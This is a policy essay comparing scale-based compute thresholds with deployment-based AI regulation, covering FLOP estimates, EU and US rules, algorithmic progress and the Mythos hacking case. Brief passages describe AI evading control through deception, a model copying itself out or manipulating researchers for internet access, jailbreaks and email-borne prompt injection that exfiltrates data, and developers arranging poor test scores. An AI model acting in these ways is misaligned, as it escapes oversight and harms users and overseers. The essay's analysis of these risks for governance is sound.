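# Whether advanced AI risk is driven by model scale or by control of physical and critical systems

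## What exactly do the two sides disagree about?

Governments that want to prevent large-scale harm from artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide which AI products need the strictest rules. Supporters of the **scale view** say that danger grows with the size and capability of the model, the trained program at the core of an AI product. They would place the strictest duties on the largest models, before anyone decides how to use them. Supporters of the **deployment view** say that serious harm depends on what a model is connected to. They worry less about a model that only writes text than about a simple program that runs a chlorine pump, and would place the strictest duties on whoever connects software to machinery, infrastructure or another system on which many lives depend.

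The dispute took its present form in 2023. On October 30, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to the government when they used more than a set amount of computation in training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, describes this as the first working compute threshold. Soon afterwards, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared the idea to regulating high-horsepower motors (*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*). President Trump revoked the order when he took office. By then, the European Union (EU) had written its own threshold into its AI Act.

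### Training compute and the usual estimate

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model processes text. The text is split into tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. **Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

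Training compute is a total number of operations, not a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens it to the distance a car has travelled. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, mistakenly describe a proposed Californian threshold of 10^26 operations as operations "per second", which would make it a measure of how fast the hardware runs. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common training processor, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full theoretical speed. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 A100s a week.

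Developers seldom need to count operations one by one, because a short formula comes close:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. When the model predicts the next token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training also runs backward through the network to work out how each parameter should change, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, accounts for this by multiplying the two forward operations by three.

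Take the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of models that anyone can download. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, which is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in the American order. The same model therefore counted as a potential large-scale risk under the EU rules but fell below the American reporting threshold, though its behaviour was the same in both places.

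The formula is a rule of thumb. It leaves out the attention operation, which the GPT-3 paper puts at usually less than 10% of the total computation. Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, send each token through only a fraction of their parameters. For these models, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula for suitable models and allow an error of 30%.

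There is more disagreement about which computation to count. The EU's total for its most closely regulated models includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the computation a developer spends generating private synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on a huge body of text, partly because fine-tuning usually adds only around 1%. That reason had weakened by mid-2025, when Ball and Ramakrishnan cited industry estimates of 10 to 20% for everything after pre-training, and many observers expected the share to rise.

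### Size, compute and capability

Much confusion comes from the word "large". Strictly, a model's size is its number of parameters. Its training compute depends on both its size and the amount of text it processed, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a bigger one. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Another of its examples has 3.8 billion parameters, more than six times as many, but only 3.3 trillion tokens, and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a little over half as much.

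Parameter count and training compute can diverge even more when the models are from different years. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Qwen3-1.7B has about one hundredth as many parameters, but *UberWeb* puts its training compute at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A rule based on parameter count would rank these two models in the opposite order from a rule based on compute.

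Capability, meaning the tasks a finished model can do, is a separate matter again. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* distinguishes it from "performance", a technical score for how often and how badly the model's predictions miss. Performance improves quite smoothly as compute rises. Capability improves less predictably, and developers can raise it after pre-training at little cost. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such later improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Two models trained with identical compute can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May.

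The scale view is fundamentally a claim about capability. Compute is a proxy for capability, and it appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training the model.

### How an output becomes a physical effect

The deployment view starts with the harm. A model's output is only data until something acts on it. **Actuation** is the step that turns a computer's output into a change in the physical world, through a valve, a motor, a vehicle, a robot or a weapon. A **critical system** is one whose failure endangers many people or essential services, such as power, water, transport or payments. Some systems fit only one of these definitions. A robot vacuum cleaner has motors but isn't critical. A payment network is critical because its failure can leave a country unable to buy food, even though it moves nothing physical. The deployment view covers both machinery and critical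 systems that don't control machinery.

A model's output can reach a pump or a valve in three ways, and one imaginary waterworks is enough to show them.

- **Granted control.** The operator connects a model to the dosing equipment and lets it set the chlorine level. If the model errs, the equipment carries out the error.
- **Seized control.** Nobody gave the model access. The model, or an attacker using it, finds a weakness in the plant's network and sends commands to the controllers.
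- **Control through people.** The model never touches the network. It produces a convincing false alarm, and an engineer opens the valve by hand. Instructions that help someone make a poison also belong here, since a person does the physical work.

Real cases can combine working through a person with seizing control of a system. For example, a forged email can trick an engineer into giving up a password, which the sender then uses to take control.

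In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems, provide terms for this difference. They use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world, such as robotic actuators, or screens and the people who look at them. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using its present affordances to gain more. For example, a model with no internet access may have the absolute capability to browse the web but not the contextual capability.

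Control that an operator grants to an AI system is a contextual capability, and an inspector can find it by listing what the operator has connected to the system. This method may miss a system's ability to seize control of equipment, because the connection it would use may not exist on the day of the inspection. Persuasion is also hard to inspect for this way, because it works through an ordinary screen, which almost every system has.

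Ng considers these possibilities in a hypothetical estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction. One step in the estimate is a rogue system gaining access to nuclear weapons or manipulating people into using them, and he puts the probability of that step at less than 1%. But extinction is far more extreme than a poisoned town or a week-long blackout, so this figure is little help in estimating the odds of such events, which most rules on critical systems exist to prevent.

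### The two-by-two grid

Sorting AI systems into a grid by size and by connection to physical or critical systems narrows the disagreement. "Large" here means high in both compute and capability, though the two are only roughly correlated in real models.

| | Not connected to physical or critical systems | Connected to physical or critical systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Large model** | A frontier model (one near the highest capability of its time) that answers questions in a chat window | A frontier model that schedules power stations for a grid operator |
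| **Small model** | A spam filter on a phone | A small program that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks |

Supporters of the scale view worry about both cells in the top row, which contain the large models. Supporters of the deployment view worry about both cells in the right-hand column, which contain the models that control critical systems. Neither side worries about the spam filter, and both want strict requirements for the model that schedules power stations. They disagree about the large model that only chats with users and the small model that controls chlorine.

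The grid treats the two properties as independent. Sharkey and colleagues do the same when they call absolute capabilities and affordances "orthogonal" and recommend closer auditing as either one rises. But they also give a reason to doubt that the two stay independent. A very capable model is worth stealing, and might copy itself out of its developer's computers. With access only to a terminal, it might even manipulate the researchers at the other end into granting it internet access. This last case is an untested thought experiment, but most of the dispute depends on whether capable models do tend to acquire connections. If they do, the chat-window model will not reliably stay in the left-hand column, and a regulator who waits for someone to connect it may wait too long. If they do not, regulators can safely leave it alone until someone connects it, as the deployment view holds.

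### What causes harm, and where duties should go

This debate often mixes a causal question with a regulatory one. The causal question is whether serious harm comes from a model's abilities or from its connections to other systems. The regulatory question is who should bear legal duties, and when. Answering the first does not settle the second, because the best choice of who bears a duty also depends on who can detect the problem, who can afford to fix it and whom the law can reach.

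Ball and Ramakrishnan show that someone can lean towards one side on what causes the risk and towards the other on when regulation should begin. They lean towards the deployment view of the cause, writing that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se" and that safety often belongs to the systems and processes around a model. But they reject rules on uses as a first resort for frontier AI, arguing that some dangerous traits, such as a tendency to deceive, would arise during training, where a user could neither see nor repair them. They do not want a compute threshold either. They propose duties on the largest developers, for instance any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. These duties would begin before anyone has chosen a use, which resembles the timing of regulation under the scale view.

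Someone can also consistently believe that scale adds to the risk and still want to regulate only applications. Ng, who compares models to motors, grants that people can build more dangerous things with large motors than with small ones, but he would regulate only applications. Someone much more worried than Ng about large models could reach the same conclusion because Meta has published its 405-billion-parameter Llama model for anyone to download. A duty on Meta does little about a copy already on someone else's server, whereas a duty on waterworks and grid operators applies whichever model they install.

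### Strong and moderate versions

The strong version of the scale view is that a sufficiently large model is dangerous whatever its use, so crossing a compute threshold is enough to justify the full set of duties. Ng attributes the first claim to unnamed organisations that call large models "inherently more dangerous". The better-argued defences of thresholds are moderate. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and want to use it as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would trigger notification duties and a closer examination, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. They add that most AI rules should not depend on compute, and that harms such as discrimination in hiring call for rules on the application.

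The strong deployment view is that AI cannot cause a catastrophe without controlling a physical or critical system, and that the law should regulate applications, not models. Ng comes close to this view, but he considers reach as well as function. He would require more transparency from a social network with 100 million users than from a message board with 100, though neither controls machinery. The moderate view is that a model's connections to physical or critical systems mostly determine how bad a failure can be, and that most duties should depend on those connections. On this view, some tests of the model itself are also reasonable, above all for abilities that would let it gain access nobody gave it.

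Moderates on the two sides are much closer together than people who hold the strong positions. Both would inspect the waterworks and accept some testing of frontier models, but they disagree about when to test the chat-window model. Moderates who focus on scale would require testing because the model is large, before there is any sign of danger. Moderates who focus on deployment would first want evidence that a model of this kind can affect the pump from the chat window.

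## Why would the largest models deserve high-risk status?

Supporters of the scale view have to explain why a regulator should examine a chat-window model that controls nothing. An early answer came from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with 24 authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper does not set out its case as a list of premises, but that case, like later defences of compute thresholds, rests on roughly five:

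1. Training a general-purpose model with more compute makes it capable of a wider range of tasks.
2. Some of those capabilities are dangerous, because someone could use them to cause large-scale harm.
3. A dangerous capability can appear even though the developer did not aim for it.
4. A general-purpose model has too many uses for regulators to police them one by one.
5. Some harm can happen before or outside any regulated use, because someone steals the model, the developer uses it internally, or the developer publishes it.

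### More compute, broader ability

The link between compute and general ability has good statistical support, at least among the leading models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Its regression separates the effect of compute from field-wide progress, the lasting advantages of particular developers, and the peculiarities of individual models.

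Among models from the same developer and release period, ten times as much compute was associated with an increase of 0.79 in the log-odds of the score, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. With ten times the compute, a model that scores 50% would score about 69%, and one that scores 80% would score about 90%.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The top model of their last period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the top model of their first. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in exam scores. This difference makes sense because a developer can make a small model unusually good or bad for its size, but no developer in these data reached the top without a great deal of compute. However, exam scores don't measure danger, and the data end in early 2025.

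### Dangerous skills, planned and unplanned

Anderljung and colleagues give four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, attacking computer networks with catastrophic effect, and evading human control through deception. They judge danger by what a model adds, so a model that repeats weapon instructions already easy to find has not made the weapon much easier to build. In 2023 this part of the case was a forecast, and they acknowledge that models then in use did not appear to have such capabilities.

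By spring 2026 there was direct evidence for one of the four. In April, Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, which would use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic publication, say that the model's skill at turning software flaws into complete attacks was one of the main reasons for the restriction. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, but the British government's AI Security Institute also found the model a step up from earlier frontier models.

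Supporters of thresholds would like to know whether anyone could have predicted this from the model's scale. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in an April 2026 newspaper column, *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, that Mythos was "right about on trend" for its size and training compute. This seems to clash with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes a "striking leap" in test scores, and with Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which estimates that the model is about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

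But Epoch AI plots ability against release date, while Ball compares Mythos with what its size and compute would predict. If a developer makes an unusually large jump in compute, its model could be well above the trend for its release date and still on trend for its compute. Ball gives no figures, so readers cannot check his comparison. If he is right, a regulator who knew the training compute could have expected roughly this level of ability, and a threshold depends on such predictions. Ball himself opposes a licensing regime because he doubts that a single body could cover all the risks of such a general technology. He prefers transparency rules and a network of private organisations that inspect developers.

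Whether dangerous skills arrive unplanned is less settled. Anderljung and colleagues point to skills, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, that improved quite suddenly as models grew, though they note that other researchers dispute these jumps. Their argument doesn't depend on the jumps, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, and users keep finding abilities after release. For example, users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems. Fine-tuning and new tools can add more abilities.

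Sources disagree on whether Mythos is an example. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post written without inside information, speculates that Anthropic did train the model on cyberattacks, through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Hacking suits this method well because a program can easily check whether an attack worked and there is plenty of free software to practise on. The post also points out that Mythos's hacking scores rose far more than most of its other scores.

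That pattern alone is weak evidence, since better coding could also have improved hacking more than other skills. But if the guess is right, the skill was intended, and the training exercises may have mattered more than the model's size. The author expects existing open models to reach a similar level within about a year if someone trains them the same way. General ability would still matter, because a model must be good at coding before this kind of training can begin. If it never completes an attack, it earns no reward and learns nothing.

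### Too many uses to police

Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, argued for regulating models in testimony to Canada's parliament, saying "There are risks that, irreducibly, come from the model" (openparliament.ca). People might use ChatGPT in health care today, in space exploration tomorrow and in software engineering the day after, he said. He argued that nobody can count all the uses of such a system, so a regulator who addresses them one at a time cannot keep up. He applied this argument only to the more extreme risks, particularly those from models with a high awareness of their own situation. For other risks he wanted rules on applications, and he called the two approaches "deeply complementary".

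Harris is surely right that nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, but supporters of the deployment view only need to list the places where a failure could kill many people or cut off an essential service. That list, which includes waterworks, power grids and payment networks, is much shorter.

Anderljung and colleagues have a better reply, based on who the dangerous users are. Criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, unlike a water company, don't operate openly or have good reasons to obey a regulator. A rule for operators in critical sectors therefore doesn't restrain them, though it may make their targets harder to attack. This premise is strong if the worry is deliberate misuse by outsiders, but it adds little if the worry is that a legitimate operator will make a mistake.

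The developer can also try to block misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues that this is probably not enough, because users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading it sends the owner's private data to the attacker.

The same paper concedes a point that helps the other side: the harmfulness of a model's action may depend almost entirely on context that the developer cannot see. A company and a propagandist can ask for much the same piece of persuasive writing. Testing the model can show that it writes persuasively, but not who will use the result or for what. In a transcript published by the UK Parliament, a committee member told Kanishka Narayan, a British minister, that several witnesses favoured managing risk at the design stage. Narayan replied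 that the government could regulate better when it could talk about the specific risks and harms of concern.

### Harm before anyone deploys the model

A finished model is a file of parameters, usually called its weights, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run it. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create and far less to use, so many more people could afford to misuse a stolen model than to build one. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a model can be stolen even before its developer deploys it.

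Their example of lost control is LLaMA, an early member of Meta's family of language models. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, which breached Meta's terms but didn't require breaking into its computers.

Internal use is the newer concern. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that nearly all the severe incidents involving Mythos happened with earlier internal versions. The company had introduced a 24-hour review before it let staff use the model more widely for autonomous work, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, during monitored internal use. A law that applied only once a customer had connected the model to a power station would not have covered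 these incidents or this behaviour when they occurred.

Supporters of the deployment view can fairly answer that internal use is also a deployment. The developer has given the model tools and network access, and a law could regulate that use whatever the model's size. This answer works less well for a stolen or published copy, because the person running it may be unknown or in another country. For those cases, the developer has to be under a duty to protect the weights from an early stage.

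Such a duty may only delay the spread of similar models. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years of their announcement. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones. Software companies can repair many flaws in seven months, but other developers would then have comparable models, even if the first developer had guarded its own well.

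### Why regulators count operations

Even a regulator who accepts all five premises needs a way to decide which models to examine. Heim and Koessler give six reasons for using training compute, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* has a similar list.

- Compute correlates with capability, and through capability with risk. Heim and Koessler regard this as the most important reason and perhaps the most disputed.
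- It is a single number, and a developer can calculate it cheaply from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use.
- It is hard to evade. With a given training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold gets a less capable model.
- A developer can estimate it before training begins, so a regulator can require protection against theft while training is still under way.
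- Outsiders can check it. A company that rents out processors can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or its training data.
- It is high only for developers with a lot of money. On Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate, processor time for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. Salaries and earlier experiments were extra.

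Other measures are closer to what regulators care about, but they are harder to use or only available later. The comparison below draws on Heim and Koessler.

| Measure | How well it tracks risk | When it is available | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Crudely | As an estimate, before training | The same compute buys more capability as methods improve |
| Tests of capability | More closely | During and after training | Tests are costly, small changes in wording alter the results, and a developer can arrange a poor score |
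| Estimates of risk | Most directly, in principle | After a long analysis | There is little historical data, so the estimate depends on expert judgement |
| Number of users | By reach, not ability | After release | It comes too late to affect training or the decision to release |

### A filter for further scrutiny

Compute is related to risk only indirectly. More compute goes with a lower error rate in training, a lower error rate with greater capability, and greater capability with more risk, but each of these links is loose. If, for illustration, each correlation were 0.8 and each quantity affected only the next, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The link between capability and risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it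 and how well society can defend itself.

For this reason, Heim and Koessler want the threshold to serve only as an initial filter, and test results to determine which safeguards apply. They think a cruder measure should generally trigger less burdensome and more provisional duties. They make an exception for a few precautions, such as guarding the model's weights, which can start as soon as a model crosses the threshold because they would be useless once the weights were stolen. Even these should be removable if the model turns out to be harmless.

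Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to decide what needs closer assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller assessment of the ecological risk only if it does. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the large-scale risks they create, without presuming that every such platform is harmful. Compute is a somewhat weaker indicator of risk than contaminant concentration, because floating-point operations don't cause harm directly as contaminants do.

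*Frontier AI Regulation* illustrates the second stage with three examples. A chatbot that can answer school-level biology questions would face no extra restrictions. An assistant that can help design vaccines, but could also help design a virus that evades them, would need strong safeguards and perhaps checks on users' identities. The developer should not release an assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, and should consider deleting it. All three models might have crossed the same compute threshold.

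### Who bears the cost

Critics object that thresholds protect large companies from competition. Anderljung and colleagues raise similar concerns about their own proposals, warning that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences, and that regulators who rely on those companies for expertise may come to favour them.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued in 2024, soon after California Governor Gavin Newsom had questioned whether regulation should depend on compute at all, that dropping thresholds would be worse for small firms than keeping them. If regulators measured dangerous capabilities directly, without a threshold, it argued, every new model would need expensive tests, which Google could afford but many start-ups could not. The regulator would also spend its time on thousands of tests of models that almost certainly pose no danger.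 With a threshold, only a handful of the richest developers have to pay for testing.

This is a good argument against testing every model but a weak one against the deployment view, which would exempt small firms unless their products went into critical systems. It also doesn't work against Ball and Ramakrishnan's plan to put duties on the largest developers, which would exempt small firms too. The deployment view would still be expensive for some small firms, because a ten-person company that makes controllers for waterworks would face the full duties.

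A threshold also protects small firms less over time. According to Heim and Koessler, the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning processors doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from $70 million to below $9 million in a little over six years, bringing much smaller companies within the rules. A regulator could raise the threshold to exempt them again, but this would exempt increasingly capable models, because training methods also improve. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the exam performance reached in their last period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, would have required 7.5 times as much compute in their first period, which ended in 2023.

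Supporters of thresholds have not agreed on whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Transformer favours one that rises slowly, and leaves aside the question of how to handle dangerous abilities once they spread to smaller models. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a threshold could fall automatically as methods improve, much as some American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation. Compared with a rising threshold, a falling one protects the public better against capable small models but protects small firms less.

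### What this implies for small models

If all five premises hold, they justify examining the largest models before release and guarding them during training, but they do not show that any particular large model is dangerous.

They also do not show that models below the threshold are safe. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests a blanket exemption for models trained with less than, say, 10^26 operations, to avoid burdening small and academic developers. That exemption is justified only if smaller models have no reasonable chance of being dangerous. But the paper also describes a specialised drug-discovery system that produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers asked it for highly toxic molecules. Anderljung and colleagues leave such narrow models out of their definition of frontier AI and want other, more targeted laws to cover them.

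General-purpose models below the threshold also become more capable as training methods improve. Among the major developers in Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute needed to reach one modest exam score fell 50-fold. If dangerous skills follow the same course, they would first appear in the largest models, which the threshold covers, but within a few years would also appear in much smaller models that fall below it.

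## How well does training compute track dangerous capability?

A compute threshold works only if the models above it are mostly the ones with dangerous abilities. Researchers have no direct measure of danger, so most of the evidence compares training compute with general ability, which they measure with tests of mathematics, programming, science and similar subjects. Compute predicts general ability, but the exceptions have grown since 2023, when President Biden's executive order set the first threshold.

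### Compute and general ability

A single test is a poor yardstick over several years, because the best models soon score close to 100% on it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places old and new models on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They took 1,324 scores, achieved by 179 models on 38 tests, and fitted them to one equation:

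**expected score = σ(α × (C − D))**

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

The equation does not include compute, so it does not assume a link between compute and capability. When Ho and colleagues plotted the two against each other, each tenfold increase in training compute added roughly the same amount of capability. They measured that amount in three families of Llama models, because Meta used one training recipe within each family, and the average was about 0.39 units. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so 0.39 units is a little over a third of the difference between them.

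General ability is also a fair guide to particular skills. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual tests and the index, though the lowest was 0.46. Some of this correlation is automatic because each test is an input to the index. Ho and colleagues also found exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better on a programming test than its overall capability predicted, and several Claude models that did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. A model could likewise be unusually good at a dangerous skill.

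There is the least evidence for the models that worry regulators most. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) shows the expected upward trend on two tests, but it leaves out many of the top performers, including OpenAI's o1, because it lacked compute estimates for them. In the same data, newer models score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of compute.

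### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Researchers call this last effect algorithmic progress and usually express it as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. The name may be misleading, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data.

Estimates vary widely on how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling. A 2024 paper by Ho and others, covering models from 2012 to 2023, found that the compute needed for pre-training fell about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues' newer central estimate is sixfold. They estimate that the capability of leading models would have risen about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed, and they convert that gain into a reduction in compute using the slope of capability against compute in the Llama families. That slope is uncertain.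 The Llama 2 family gives a fourfold yearly reduction and the Llama 3.1 family gives a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no reduction to fiftyfold.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. This is a measure of catch-up progress, or how much less compute later developers need to reach a level that someone else has already reached, and it includes improvements made after pre-training. The estimate is probably too high, because later developers have had more time to tune their models to well-known tests, and test questions are more likely to have leaked into their training data.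 But catch-up progress is the right thing to measure here, because a compute threshold has to cover the next developer to reach a dangerous level, who will need less compute than the first.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

**years = log 10 ÷ log r**

The results for a capability that needs 10^26 operations today are:

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time until 10^25 is enough | Time until 10^24 is enough |
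|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| MIRI, low | 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| MIRI, high | 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the threshold would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years to cover the same capability. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the threshold would have to drop to about 4.6 × 10^23, less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

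Cheaper processors add to the effect. If prices keep falling at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, and algorithms improve only threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations and about $70 million in 2024 would cost a little under $1 million in 2027.

Small developers may benefit more slowly than this. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that some improvements help only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, while some other improvements do little for small models or make them worse. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate of progress at every scale because they lack the data to test anything else.

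Heim and Koessler add that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. By the time small models reach a given level of hacking skill, software companies may have fixed the flaws that this level of skill can exploit, but there may also be more malicious users.

Over time, a fixed compute threshold covers more ordinary commercial models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have exceeded 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have exceeded 10^26. A regulator who never changes the threshold will therefore spend more and more time on models that are no longer unusual, and will still miss some models trained with less compute that match the frontier of a few years earlier.

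Lowering the threshold solves the second problem only temporarily. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that dangerous training runs could eventually fit on processor clusters too small to monitor. If one consumer graphics card were enough, regulating by compute would probably be impossible.

### GPT-5 and the shift to later training

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best-known case of a model outperforming its predecessor with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says the exact figures are uncertain but that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 pre-training operations to continue that pattern.

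Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, which covers all the training that follows. Around September 2024, they found better ways to train models to reason through a problem before answering. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that previously spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training might use the new methods to get the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

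OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data and computing power for the necessary experiments, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, set to reason at length, scores 2.65. Judging by the average slope from the Llama families, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times as much training compute to close that gap with an unchanged recipe. That figure is very rough because the slope is uncertain, and part of the gap comes from GPT-5's long reasoning at the time of use.

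This is a clear counterexample to Transformer's 2024 statement that the frontier language models had "consistently been those trained with the most compute", and it is part of a broader pattern. Epoch AI estimates that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly outperform rival companies' best models.

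A threshold only has to catch the dangerous models, not rank them correctly. Ranking GPT-4.5 above GPT-5 does no harm if both exceed the threshold. Savings in training compute matter when they bring a model below it. For example, a developer who can cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance can reduce a model's training from 5 × 10^25 operations to 5 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25.

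Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, a pace they could sustain only until post-training took up a large share of the total compute budget. After that, further progress would again require more total training compute. If so, total training compute would regain some of its value as a signal of dangerous capability. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training compute on its own, but that measure would not regain its value in the same way.

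### Computation at the time of use

A finished model also uses computation each time it answers, which is called inference. A user can often get better results by paying for more of it. The model can then write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempt the task many times and keep the best attempt.

When a computer can check the result, repeated attempts can greatly raise a model's chance of completing a task without changing its training compute. If a model completes a task in 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Software attacks suit this approach because an attacker can see whether an attack worked. The British AI Security Institute has found that models score higher in simulated network attacks when they get more computation while running.

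*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating inference, finds that every existing threshold counts training compute and none imposes a duty on inference. It raises the possibility, without measuring it, that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference with extra compute when it is used.

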